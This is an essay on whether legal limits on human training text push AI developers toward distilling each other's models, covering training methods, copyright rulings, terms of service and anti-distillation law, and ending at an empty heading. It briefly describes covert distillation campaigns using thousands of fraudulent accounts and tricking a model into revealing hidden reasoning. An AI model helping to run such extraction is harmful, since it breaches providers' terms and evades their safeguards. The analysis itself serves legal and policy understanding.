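# Do legal limits on training data make AI models behave alike? Copyright, distillation and synthetic data

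## How language models are trained, and what training on another model's outputs means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from very large collections of text. Until recently, people had written nearly all of that text, but developers now also train their models on text generated by other models. Copyright suits, licensing costs and websites that block scraping have also made human writing harder to gather. One hypothesis is that legal limits on human text push companies to train on the outputs of each other's models, which makes the models behave alike. To judge this hypothesis, we need to know how text is used in training and what one model can pick up from another's outputs.

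### The stages of training

Training starts from a network whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are random. The developer cuts a huge body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts each token better from the ones before it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity to maximize as

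L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the model's parameters. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is always the next token. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

Commercial developers seldom publish their training data, so the clearest example comes from a nonprofit, the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every dataset behind a family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources including web pages, academic PDFs and computer code. A much shorter stage called midtraining followed, using 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, programming and question answering. About 57 percent of those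 tokens came from sources that the team labels synthetic. Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote or rewrote, whether it was the developer's own model or someone else's. A good deal of synthetic data therefore went into Olmo 3 before the base model was finished.

Training after the base model is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer pairs example prompts with the answers the model should give and continues the next-token training on those answers. People wrote the early datasets, but the Olmo team had other models answer most of the roughly 2.25 million prompts it assembled for its larger reasoning model. QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, supplied most of the answers on mathematics, programming and precise instructions. DeepSeek R1, from another Chinese developer, answered the chat and safety prompts. The team then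 deleted examples that mentioned other model developers and examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. This suggests the team expected a model to pick up such things from the answers it was trained on.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the developer trains the main model to score well with that network. The data are prompts and human rankings. When answers can be checked, as in the maths and code examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a program can grade them, and the data are questions with known solutions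 or software tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied this kind of training directly to a base model, rewarding only correct final answers and a required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and that stage used no worked solutions from people or other models.

When no program can check an answer, developers increasingly use a model to judge it. DeepSeek used its own DeepSeek-V3 to compare answers and built a reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 of the resulting pairs. The Olmo team used Alibaba's Qwen3 32B to judge open-ended chat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a judge's biases may pass into the model it grades. One company's preferences could therefore enter another company's model even if the second model never trains on text from the first. Reinforcement learning is also limited in what it can undo, because it "cannot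 reinforce an attempt the model never makes", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training. It selects among behaviors left by earlier stages, and if those stages relied on another model's answers, some of those behaviors came from that model.

### Distillation with and without the teacher's probabilities

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When the two belong to different developers, this is cross-developer distillation.

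The fullest version uses more than the teacher's text. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90 percent to Canberra, 8 percent to Sydney and 2 percent to everything else. A developer who can read those numbers trains the student to match all of them, by minimizing

Loss = Σₜ D( q(· | x₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x₍<t₎) )

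where q is the teacher's distribution at position t given the preceding text, p is the student's, and D measures how far apart they are. The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q · log(q/p) over all possible tokens, which is zero when the two distributions agree. A student trained this way acquires the right answer, and also the teacher's tendency to drift toward Sydney. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this setting white-box distillation. Besides the probabilities, it normally needs teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, a condition that *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) spells out.

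An outsider can rarely do this with a closed model, meaning one whose owner sells access but keeps the parameters private, because such a model usually returns only text. The student is trained on the answer "Canberra" without any probability for Sydney. The loss then reduces to −log p(Canberra), which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. *SODA* (2026), a paper on this text-only (or "black-box") setting, describes such fine-tuning as the dominant method and text-only access as the practical reality with models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

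The restriction does not change the distribution the student is trained to match, but the student must now learn it from samples instead of seeing the probabilities directly. If the developer asks the same question many times, Sydney appears in about 8 percent of the replies, and the student's average loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot affect. Most developers, however, would pay for only one or a few answers per prompt. With so few, most of the rarer alternatives are missing, while the teacher's common habits appear in answer after answer.

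In an experiment by Chi and colleagues, phrasing transferred from teacher to student more readily than quality did. They trained several openly available models on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts. On an automatic quality score where the teacher got 51.7, plain fine-tuning raised a 14-billion-parameter student from 50.0 to 50.6. A more elaborate method, which rewards the student when a second network cannot tell its answers from the teacher's, reached 52.1. But the plainly fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat. This is probably because, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* explains, a written answer mixes the teacher's decisions with its style, and a student that trains on the text picks up both.

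### Four sources of model-written text

Model-written text can enter a training set from the developer's own models, rivals' closed models, openly released models, or, by accident, the web.

Leading AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions of them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). For example, *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models partly by distillation from the two largest.

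Developers get text from a rival's closed model through the same paid interface that customers use. At most large AI companies, the terms of service are a contract that forbids using outputs to train competing models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of covertly training on outputs from its model Claude. The Olmo team, by contrast, openly reports using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9 percent of the midtraining tokens.

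Anybody can download the parameters of an openly released model, run it without asking the owner, and read its full probabilities. Licences can still restrict how developers use the outputs. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use a dataset of rewritten mathematical web pages, but it had been produced with Llama, the model family of the US company Meta, and restrictions in Llama's licence carried over to the dataset. The team ran the same rewriting instructions through Qwen3 and used that version instead. In this case, the licence changed whose model wrote the synthetic data but had little effect on the amount.

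Web contamination is model-written text that enters a training set unintentionally because somebody published it online. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the error rates of AI-text detectors. They estimate that 24 percent of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. These figures are shares of pages rather than words, and they describe the web before developers filter it. The share was 11.6 percent on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5 percent on the least linked, so a training set that favors prominent sites would contain less of this text. DeepSeek reported that web pages in its base model's training data held many answers that OpenAI's models had written.

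Only the last three of these sources (rivals' closed models, open models and contaminated web pages) can directly pass one developer's habits to another, because the text they supply may come from a different company's model. A company that trains on its own model's text may reinforce habits its models already have, but it doesn't directly pick up another developer's.

Habits can also pass between models indirectly, in stages. A company's own teacher model may have been trained on a competitor's answers. Public datasets can add further steps. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that traces where post-training datasets come from, reports that most new open ones rework or distill earlier ones. For example, DeepSeek R1 wrote some of the Olmo training answers, which the Olmo team then published. Anyone who now trains a model on that collection is training it partly on DeepSeek R1's outputs, perhaps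 without knowing it.

### What it means for models to behave alike

In a behavioral monoculture, models from different developers share values, habits and failures, so using several of them adds little variety. Models can share some of these traits without sharing the others.

Models share a style when their wording, tone and layout are similar, for example when they use the same stock phrases. They share answers when they give the same response to the same question. Two good models should agree on the capital of Australia, so agreement is more informative when the request is open, such as a request to name a character in a story. A model's values show in what it refuses, which side it favors in a moral dilemma, and how it weighs honesty against kindness. Two models could have the same values but different styles, or the reverse.

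For anyone who uses one model to check another, shared failures are the most consequential similarity. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1 question in 100, and comparing their answers exposes nine out of ten of the first model's errors. If they instead fail on exactly the same questions in exactly the same way, both are wrong on 10 in 100, and the comparison exposes none of those errors. Correlated errors are mistakes that different models make on the same inputs more often than chance and their accuracy would predict. The definition includes accuracy because two models that are each right 99 percent of the time will almost always agree, with no common cause beyond being right.

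Style is easier to detect than values or failures, and probably easier to transmit. Shared style is therefore weak evidence of a full monoculture, which also requires shared values and failures.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The argument that legal limits on training data make models behave alike is a chain of four claims:

1. The law limits the human text that developers can use.
2. Developers respond by training on model outputs.
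3. Those outputs come from few teachers.
4. Students inherit their teachers' behavior.

Each claim could fail while the others hold. Developers might face real legal limits and respond by buying licences. They might turn to synthetic data but make it with their own models, so there would be nearly as many teacher models as developers. Or they might all use the same two or three teachers, but their models might pick up mathematical technique and turns of phrase while later training replaces the values. The full chain is also less likely to hold than it seems when read through. If each of the four claims had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 41 percent. Part of the chain could still matter by itself. If a few teachers do shape everyone's models, those models will be alike whether copyright law or convenience led developers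 to those teachers.

There are three main views on whether legal limits on training data make models behave alike. The first is that limits on using human text push developers to train on the outputs of other companies' models, which spreads those models' behavior. The second is that the law now discourages training on rivals' outputs, which reduces this kind of similarity. The third is that models become alike for reasons other than distillation, such as overlapping web data and similar training methods, and would do so under almost any copyright rule.

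## The view that limits on human text push developers toward model outputs

This view holds that if lawsuits, blocked websites and licence fees make human writing more expensive, developers have a reason to look for a substitute. One substitute is model-written text, which several AI companies sell by the million tokens. There is strong evidence that human text has become more expensive and riskier to use, but much less that developers have responded by training on other companies' outputs.

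### What Anthropic paid $1.5 billion for

The largest known bill so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors began in 2024. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). By then, authors and publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed.

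It is easy to read this as a penalty for training a model on books, but the court had already decided that training was lawful. The reasoning is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup. Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission, and judges decide it by weighing four factors. Alsup weighed them separately for three sets of copies that Anthropic had made:

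| Factor | Copies used to train models | Bought books, scanned | Pirated books kept in a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | favors fair use | favors fair use | against |
| Nature of the work | against | against | against |
| Amount copied | favors fair use | favors fair use | against |
| Effect on the market | favors fair use | neutral | against |
| Result | fair use | fair use | not fair use |

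Alsup's main reason on training was that the use was "transformative", meaning it served a new purpose and did not simply replace the books. He reasoned that people read books and then write their own without owing the author a fee each time they draw on what they read. It also mattered that the authors never alleged that Claude had given users copies of their work.

Anthropic paid the settlement because of its pirated library. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites and planned to keep them forever, including books it had decided not to train on. Judge Alsup sent only the claims over that library to trial, and Anthropic settled before the trial began. Under his ruling, a company that had bought the same books, scanned them and trained the same model would have owed the authors nothing.

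The class also covered far fewer works than the number of files downloaded. The plaintiffs' *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) limits it to works that had a standard book number and that their owners had registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Many of the downloaded files were duplicates, and others fell outside those limits. The $1.5 billion comes to roughly $210 for each pirated copy, including those outside the class.

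### The lawsuits of 2026

Other rightsholders have kept suing. Keith Kupferschmid, head of the rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance, counted over 100 suits against AI companies in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (2026). OpenAI has been sued most often. An unofficial count in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *wikiHow sues OpenAI for copyright infringement* (2026) listed 24 suits against it by August, about twice as many as against Anthropic. Britannica and Merriam-Webster are among the plaintiffs suing OpenAI, according to Angelo's *The dictionaries are suing OpenAI for ‘massive’ copyright infringement* (2026). The publisher of the "Chicken Soup for the Soul" books opted out of the *Bartz* settlement and sued eight companies at once, including Google, Meta, Apple and Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of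 AI Giants* (2026).

The music cases involve the largest sums. On August 28, 2026, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and cofounder Benjamin Mann. They say the company infringed tens of thousands of compositions, and they want up to $150,000 for each work it infringed willfully. Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* (2026) notes that the publishing arms of all three major music companies are now suing Anthropic. Universal and two other publishers had sued in January over more than 20,000 works. They sought over $3 billion, and the maximum rate for 20,000 works comes to $3 billion.

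Much of the Sony and Warner case repeats *Bartz*. Two of its four counts concern the same pirate downloads, which the publishers say also contained lyrics and sheet music. Those counts would not apply to a developer that never used pirate sites. But the publishers also allege that Anthropic scraped lyrics from websites that had licensed them (Fortune, 2026), and that Claude repeats lyrics word for word.

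wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, makes a similar claim about OpenAI. It sued on August 21, 2026 over 11,211 articles and cites prompts that led GPT-4 to reproduce several sentences exactly. According to IPWatchdog's *WikiHow Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT’s Use of Its How-To Library* (2026), wikiHow had approached OpenAI about a licence in 2024 and says the company never seriously pursued one, though it had signed deals with other publishers. Besides damages, wikiHow wants an injunction barring OpenAI from operating any model trained on its works without permission. For a developer this could be worse than a fine, since there is no easy way to take one website back out of a finished model.

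These claims about outputs matter because Alsup did not rule on any like them in *Bartz*. He wrote that authors who found infringing outputs would have a different case, and the new plaintiffs say they have found some. Even if they win on that ground, developers would not necessarily have to replace human text in training. They could filter what the model shows to users, as Anthropic did in *Bartz*, or train in a way that reduces memorization. The music publishers say that users can get around Anthropic's filters by rephrasing a request, so filtering may not be enough.

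### European courts

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court held that OpenAI infringed copyright when its models memorized the lyrics in their parameters, and again when ChatGPT reproduced them.

European law has no general fair use defense, but it has exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Lawyers disagree about whether these exceptions cover generative AI at all, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* interprets the Munich court's ruling to mean that they may cover training, but only if the model does not memorize protected works. This is hard to guarantee for a model trained on trillions of tokens. The German law firm HÄRTING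 sees very good arguments that developers who can't rule out memorization will need licences from bodies such as GEMA.

The ruling's reach is still uncertain because it is a first-instance decision, OpenAI announced an appeal, and a British court had ruled very differently days earlier, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. The EU's highest court has yet to decide *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian case that should settle some of the same questions. In 2026 its Advocate General, who advises the judges, found that chatbots may infringe publishers' rights when they reuse press articles in real time, according to Digital Policy Alert. That finding concerns what a chatbot fetches while answering, not its training data.

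### Blocked crawlers and paid access

Developers also face limits set by websites rather than courts. Most web text reaches them through crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers should stay away. The file is only a request, which crawlers can ignore.

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how quickly such requests spread after ChatGPT appeared. They examined about 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training sets. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5 percent of the tokens in C4, one of those sets, and at least 28 percent of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4. These figures are more than two years old and describe the start of the trend, but they show clearly that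 the restrictions fell disproportionately on the better sources.

Some sites now block AI crawlers instead of just asking them to stay away. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. It also started testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. If charging becomes common, ordinary web text that has been free to crawl will have a price.

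It is unclear how much text these limits remove. In August 2023, wikiHow asked OpenAI's training crawler not to visit its site, and in 2025 it blocked two more of the company's bots. It says OpenAI's crawlers still reached the site 148,529 times between May and July 2026. If that is right, the requests gave wikiHow a better argument in court but did not reduce OpenAI's access to the articles.

A new block also doesn't affect copies that developers already hold. A company that crawled the web in 2020 still has pages that a newcomer can't collect today. The limits therefore restrict newer and smaller developers most, and the hypothesis is more plausible for them than for the industry as a whole. California's A.B. 412, a bill that lawmakers were considering in June 2026, could have a similar effect because it would require developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works they train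 on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in an article that Techdirt republished that nobody could fully comply, and that large companies would hire lawyers while small ones might give up.

### What 100,000 books cost, and what a model's text costs

At the *Bartz* rate of $3,000 per book, 100,000 books would cost a developer $300 million. If a leading closed model's output costs $25 per million tokens, a round number used for illustration, a billion tokens would cost $25,000, or 1/12,000 as much.

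This overstates the gap, because the books contain more text. If an average book is 100,000 tokens long, 100,000 books hold 10 billion tokens, and the same amount of model output costs $250,000. The books still cost 1,200 times as much. If developers really faced these two prices, they would probably switch to model output.

But the $3,000 per book in *Bartz* is the amount both sides accepted to end a lawsuit, not a price negotiated for permission to use a book. It depended on the damages a jury might have awarded and on the chance that the authors would lose. The *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* defends the amount as four times the legal minimum for each work and stresses that success at trial was not assured. It does not estimate what the text was worth as training data, and a forgotten manual counts the same as a bestseller. In return, Anthropic received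 a release from legal claims over the listed works, not a licence to train on books in future.

The lawful alternative, buying and scanning print books, is far cheaper. Alsup recorded that Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print books, often used ones, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages. He did not give a cost per book. If buying and scanning one costs $20, then 100,000 cost $2 million.

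The argument about prices is stronger if it includes legal risk. *Bartz* is one trial judge's opinion, and a higher court could disagree. If a developer sees a 10 percent chance of someday having to pay the *Bartz* rate for books it bought and scanned, the expected cost of a $20 book rises by $300.

| Source of about 10 billion tokens | Assumed price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Books at the *Bartz* rate | $3,000 a book | $300 million |
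| Bought and scanned books, with a 10% chance of later paying the *Bartz* rate | $320 a book | $32 million |
| Bought and scanned books, no legal risk | $20 a book | $2 million |
| Output of a leading closed model | $25 per million tokens | $250,000 |

On these numbers, most of the cost of a lawfully bought book comes from legal uncertainty, which could put pressure on a developer even if no court ever rules against it. The 10 percent is only a guess, and at 1 percent the total falls to $5 million. The table also leaves out the legal risk of using the model's output, which is not zero.

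Another weakness of the comparison is that books and model answers serve different purposes in training. Human text goes mostly into pretraining, and buying as many tokens from a model as Olmo 3's pretraining used would cost nearly $150 million at $25 per million. Other models' answers matter most in post-training, where a few million good examples are enough. A developer that loses access to news sites and novels loses facts and varied prose, which a rival's answers to mathematics questions won't replace. A rival's model could rewrite or imitate the lost text, but an openly released model, or the developer's own, could do so more cheaply.

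### What developers did when pirated books became risky

If legal risk drives developers toward model outputs, some of them should have said so in technical reports or in internal documents disclosed in lawsuits, but there is little direct evidence of this kind. The fullest record of a developer changing course for legal reasons is in *Bartz*, where the company switched to a different source of human text.

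According to the *Order on Fair Use*, Anthropic at first took pirated books to avoid what Amodei called the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying them. It later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to a few major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, and his team bought print books in bulk.

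Legal risk changed Anthropic's behavior, which is the first part of the hypothesis. But the company switched from pirated books to purchased ones, and Alsup's account mentions no plan to replace books with another developer's outputs. Anthropic had become convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model. Alsup accepted that it could have built one without them by paying staff writers, having engineers improve bad examples and spending more on computing, but he assumed this would have cost more.

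Anthropic is only one example, and perhaps not the most informative one. It was near the frontier and had few stronger models to learn from, and model-written text was worse in early 2024 than it is now. A smaller developer that couldn't afford millions of books but had access to several better models might have chosen differently, and might have avoided putting its reasons in writing.

The Olmo 3 team had a legal reason for switching from Llama to Qwen3. This is good evidence that licences affect which model a developer uses as a source, but it doesn't show whether copyright in human writing made the team want synthetic data at all. Developers have another obvious reason to want it for mathematics and programming, because people rarely write out their reasoning step by step in the form that a model needs.

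The copyright suits fall mainly on large US companies, and all eight defendants in the "Chicken Soup" case are American. Anthropic, however, has accused three Chinese developers of covert distillation. If copyright suits were the main cause of cross-developer distillation, we would expect the most-sued companies to distill the most, but the public accusations point the other way. This is only weak evidence against litigation as the main driver, because accusations cover only developers who have been caught or suspected, and a company can react to lawsuits against others.

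### US courts and the Justice Department have mostly sided with developers

The pressure would be much greater if US courts had held that training requires a licence. So far the leading decisions on generative models have gone the other way. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about books used to train Llama, another judge in Alsup's district also ruled for the developer in 2025. (*Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a trial judge rejected fair use, concerned a legal search tool that competed with its source and wrote no text of its own.)

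According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the judge in *Kadrey* considered three kinds of market harm: a model could output copies of a book, unlicensed training could deprive the author of fees for training licences, or a model could produce new works that compete with the book for readers without copying it. The judge held that authors have no legal right to the market in training licences, and Judge Alsup reached the same conclusion in *Bartz*. If lost licence fees don't count as harm, a developer can refuse to pay them and still claim fair use, so owners can charge only for what a licence adds, such as convenient access or freedom from lawsuits.

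The two judges differed about competition from new works. Alsup compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. The *Kadrey* judge found no harm from such competition on the evidence in that case but was open to the argument in future ones. A plaintiff with good sales data might therefore win where the *Kadrey* authors lost, so the question remains open for developers.

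On September 1, 2026, the US Justice Department also sided with the developers, in the case that the *New York Times* and other publishers have brought against OpenAI. It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's opinion. This was the federal government's first direct intervention in the lawsuits over training data for generative AI, according to *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026). The department called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". It argued that requiring developers to license everything would make training impermissible and give an advantage to foreign adversaries who face no such requirement.

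The court doesn't have to agree, and the statement has no force outside the United States, but it makes a strict licensing rule look less likely there. The hypothesis would be most convincing in the situation the statement describes. If developers could not train without licensing everything, they would have a strong reason to look for text that needed no licence from a human author.

Buying and scanning works only for books and other material sold in print, not for websites such as wikiHow. It has also drawn opposition. Sony and Warner list Anthropic's scanning among their complaints and quote a 2024 planning document in which the company wrote that it did not want the work known. Fortune reports a public backlash against the scanning project in August 2026. None of this has changed Alsup's ruling that the scanning was lawful.

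### Models trained on open or licensed text

A developer who wants to avoid both copyright suits and rivals' outputs can train only on text whose owners permit it. Two projects from 2025 suggest how well this can work.

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. Llama 2 dates from 2023, however, and small models of its generation are far from the frontier.

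Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is much larger. Its biggest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The team used public web pages, including ones without an open license, but respected robots.txt and applied each site's current opt-outs to pages that crawlers had copied years earlier. It also left some tokens out of the loss so that the model was never trained to reproduce a whole passage. This lowers the chance of word-for-word memorization, the problem that the Munich court identified in *GEMA*.

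Both projects show that developers can respond to legal limits without replacing human text with a rival's outputs, but not that a company can do this and keep up with the best models. A company that accepts these restrictions and falls behind may be more tempted to train on a stronger model's outputs, so the capability gap matters as much as the amount of text available.

Careful sourcing in pretraining also doesn't determine what data is used in post-training. A developer could build a base model entirely from permitted text and still pass on the habits of another company's model in post-training, because model-written answers are the easiest to get.

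## The view that the law now discourages training on rivals' outputs

Model-written answers may be the easiest text to get, but a developer who takes them from a rival's closed model usually breaks a contract. For this reason, the second view holds that the law mostly discourages companies from distilling each other's models, and that they do it because it is cheap and stronger models are available to learn from.

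This view looks strongest when we compare two purchases by a US company. If the company buys a million used books, scans them and trains on them, it owes the authors nothing under Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*. If it instead buys a million answers from Claude and trains a competing chatbot on them, it breaks Anthropic's terms of service, and Anthropic can close its account and sue. Human text is then the legally safer purchase, but the first view depends on it being the riskier one.

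Developers have a financial motive to distill rivals' models, independent of copyright. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, believes foreign rivals can stay only six to 12 months behind US companies for 5 to 10 percent of the spending. This is a politician's estimate, but the saving would be a sufficient motive even at 50 percent. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation also lets a developer choose prompts that target the skills its own model lacks.

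How strongly the law discourages this depends on what a company can do to a rival that has trained on its outputs.

### Copyright in a model's answers

AI companies can't easily claim copyright in their models' answers, because US copyright protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear the case. Karim (2026) concludes in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that training on such outputs does not infringe copyright, at least under traditional doctrine. A user who heavily edits an answer may own the edited version, but the AI company gains no rights from those edits. For years, OpenAI's terms have assigned to the user any rights the company has in the output.

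Copyright does not protect methods or functional processes, so a company would have a weak claim if it argued instead that the student copies how its model behaves. Karim cites *Lotus v. Borland*, in which a court let a software company copy the menu commands of a rival's spreadsheet.

An AI company could also claim that its training set is a protected compilation, like an anthology. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, explains why this claim would probably fail. A compilation gets copyright protection only if its contents are creatively selected and arranged, and scraping everything available involves little creativity. The model's answers also don't reveal which works the company selected. Most of those works belong to other people, many of whom are suing the AI companies.

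A distiller would need a fair use defense only if the company owned a copyright in its model's outputs. That defense might be weaker than in the book cases, because a student model can compete directly with its teacher, much as the legal search tool in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* competed with its source.

### Terms of service

A contract claim avoids the problem of authorship. The AI company has to prove that the developer accepted the terms, broke the ban on training competing models, and caused a loss. The first two should be fairly easy to prove when the developer has registered under its own name and described its training data in a technical report.

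Loss is harder to prove. Anthropic has counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts. If each answer held 1,000 tokens, the answers would cost about $400,000 at $25 per million tokens, and a customer who paid that bill has already paid for the text. Anthropic's main complaint would be about the customers it later lost to the model trained on those answers, and it would have to show how many of them left because of the answers rather than the rival's own work.

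The larger doubt is whether courts would enforce the ban. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford found that people regularly broke such terms, but that no AI company had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order. They think the companies had good reason to hold back. Model outputs are mostly not copyrightable, so it is unclear what the company is licensing, and federal copyright law may override a contract that tries to recreate copyright protection for them.

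Courts disagree about that last point, which lawyers call preemption. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, although copyright didn't protect them. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had breached a contract by copying its transcriptions, because the claim was too similar to a copyright claim. An AI company could argue that a ban on training differs from a ban on copying. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less willing to enforce bans on building competitors than bans on harmful uses. They welcome this because bans on building competitors limit competition and discourage research.

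Under the *ProCD* reasoning, a contract binds only those who accept it, so Anthropic's terms can't bind a developer who downloads a public dataset of Claude's answers and has never opened an Anthropic account. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying other people's conversations as an elusive route that remains even if companies stop direct attacks.

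Still, a company can close an account without going to court. A developer whose engineers depend on a rival's model to write code could lose that access too, which may be a stronger deterrent than damages.

### Trade secrets and computer fraud

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company must show that it had valuable information, that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and that someone obtained it by improper means. An answer sent to any paying customer is unlikely to qualify as a secret. The company would have to argue that the secret is the capability behind the answers, and then prove that the other model acquired that capability from them. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, expects this link to be technically complex and the case to be hard to win. The Act also excludes reverse engineering, or working out how a product works by studying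 it, from its definition of improper means.

However, in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that someone who used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes might have misappropriated the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sending a model millions of systematic prompts looks somewhat similar. The model owner's claim would be stronger still if the distiller had tricked the model into revealing reasoning that the owner tries to hide.

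The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to look at information does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a genuine account therefore probably doesn't break it by training on a model's answers. Someone who keeps opening accounts under false names after the company has banned them faces much more legal risk. The Center for Data Innovation thinks that campaigns using thousands of fraudulent accounts likely violate the act, but that the United States often can't enforce a prosecution against people abroad, especially in China, even if it can identify them.

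The hacking law mainly restricts how a distiller gets access and does little to restrict the training itself. It would apply most strongly to an anonymous network of accounts run from abroad, where it is hardest to enforce, and most weakly to an American company that signs up honestly and pays its bill.

### Export controls and sanctions

The US government can restrict foreign organizations without a trial. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, and US suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods. A committee of government agencies can add an organization if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the organization acts against US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is much easier to meet than proving a loss in court.

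*AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS, recommends that the government use the list against distillers and consider sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. But that law concerns significant theft of trade secrets, so the government would face the same question of whether a model's answers contain trade secrets.

Both tools work only if the target wants something the United States can withhold. Chinese developers already face limits on buying advanced US chips, so a listing may harm them less than it would a company that buys freely. The Center for Data Innovation doubts that such measures would do much against state-backed labs. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also doubts that the US government's plan will frighten Chinese labs.

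### Two bills in Congress

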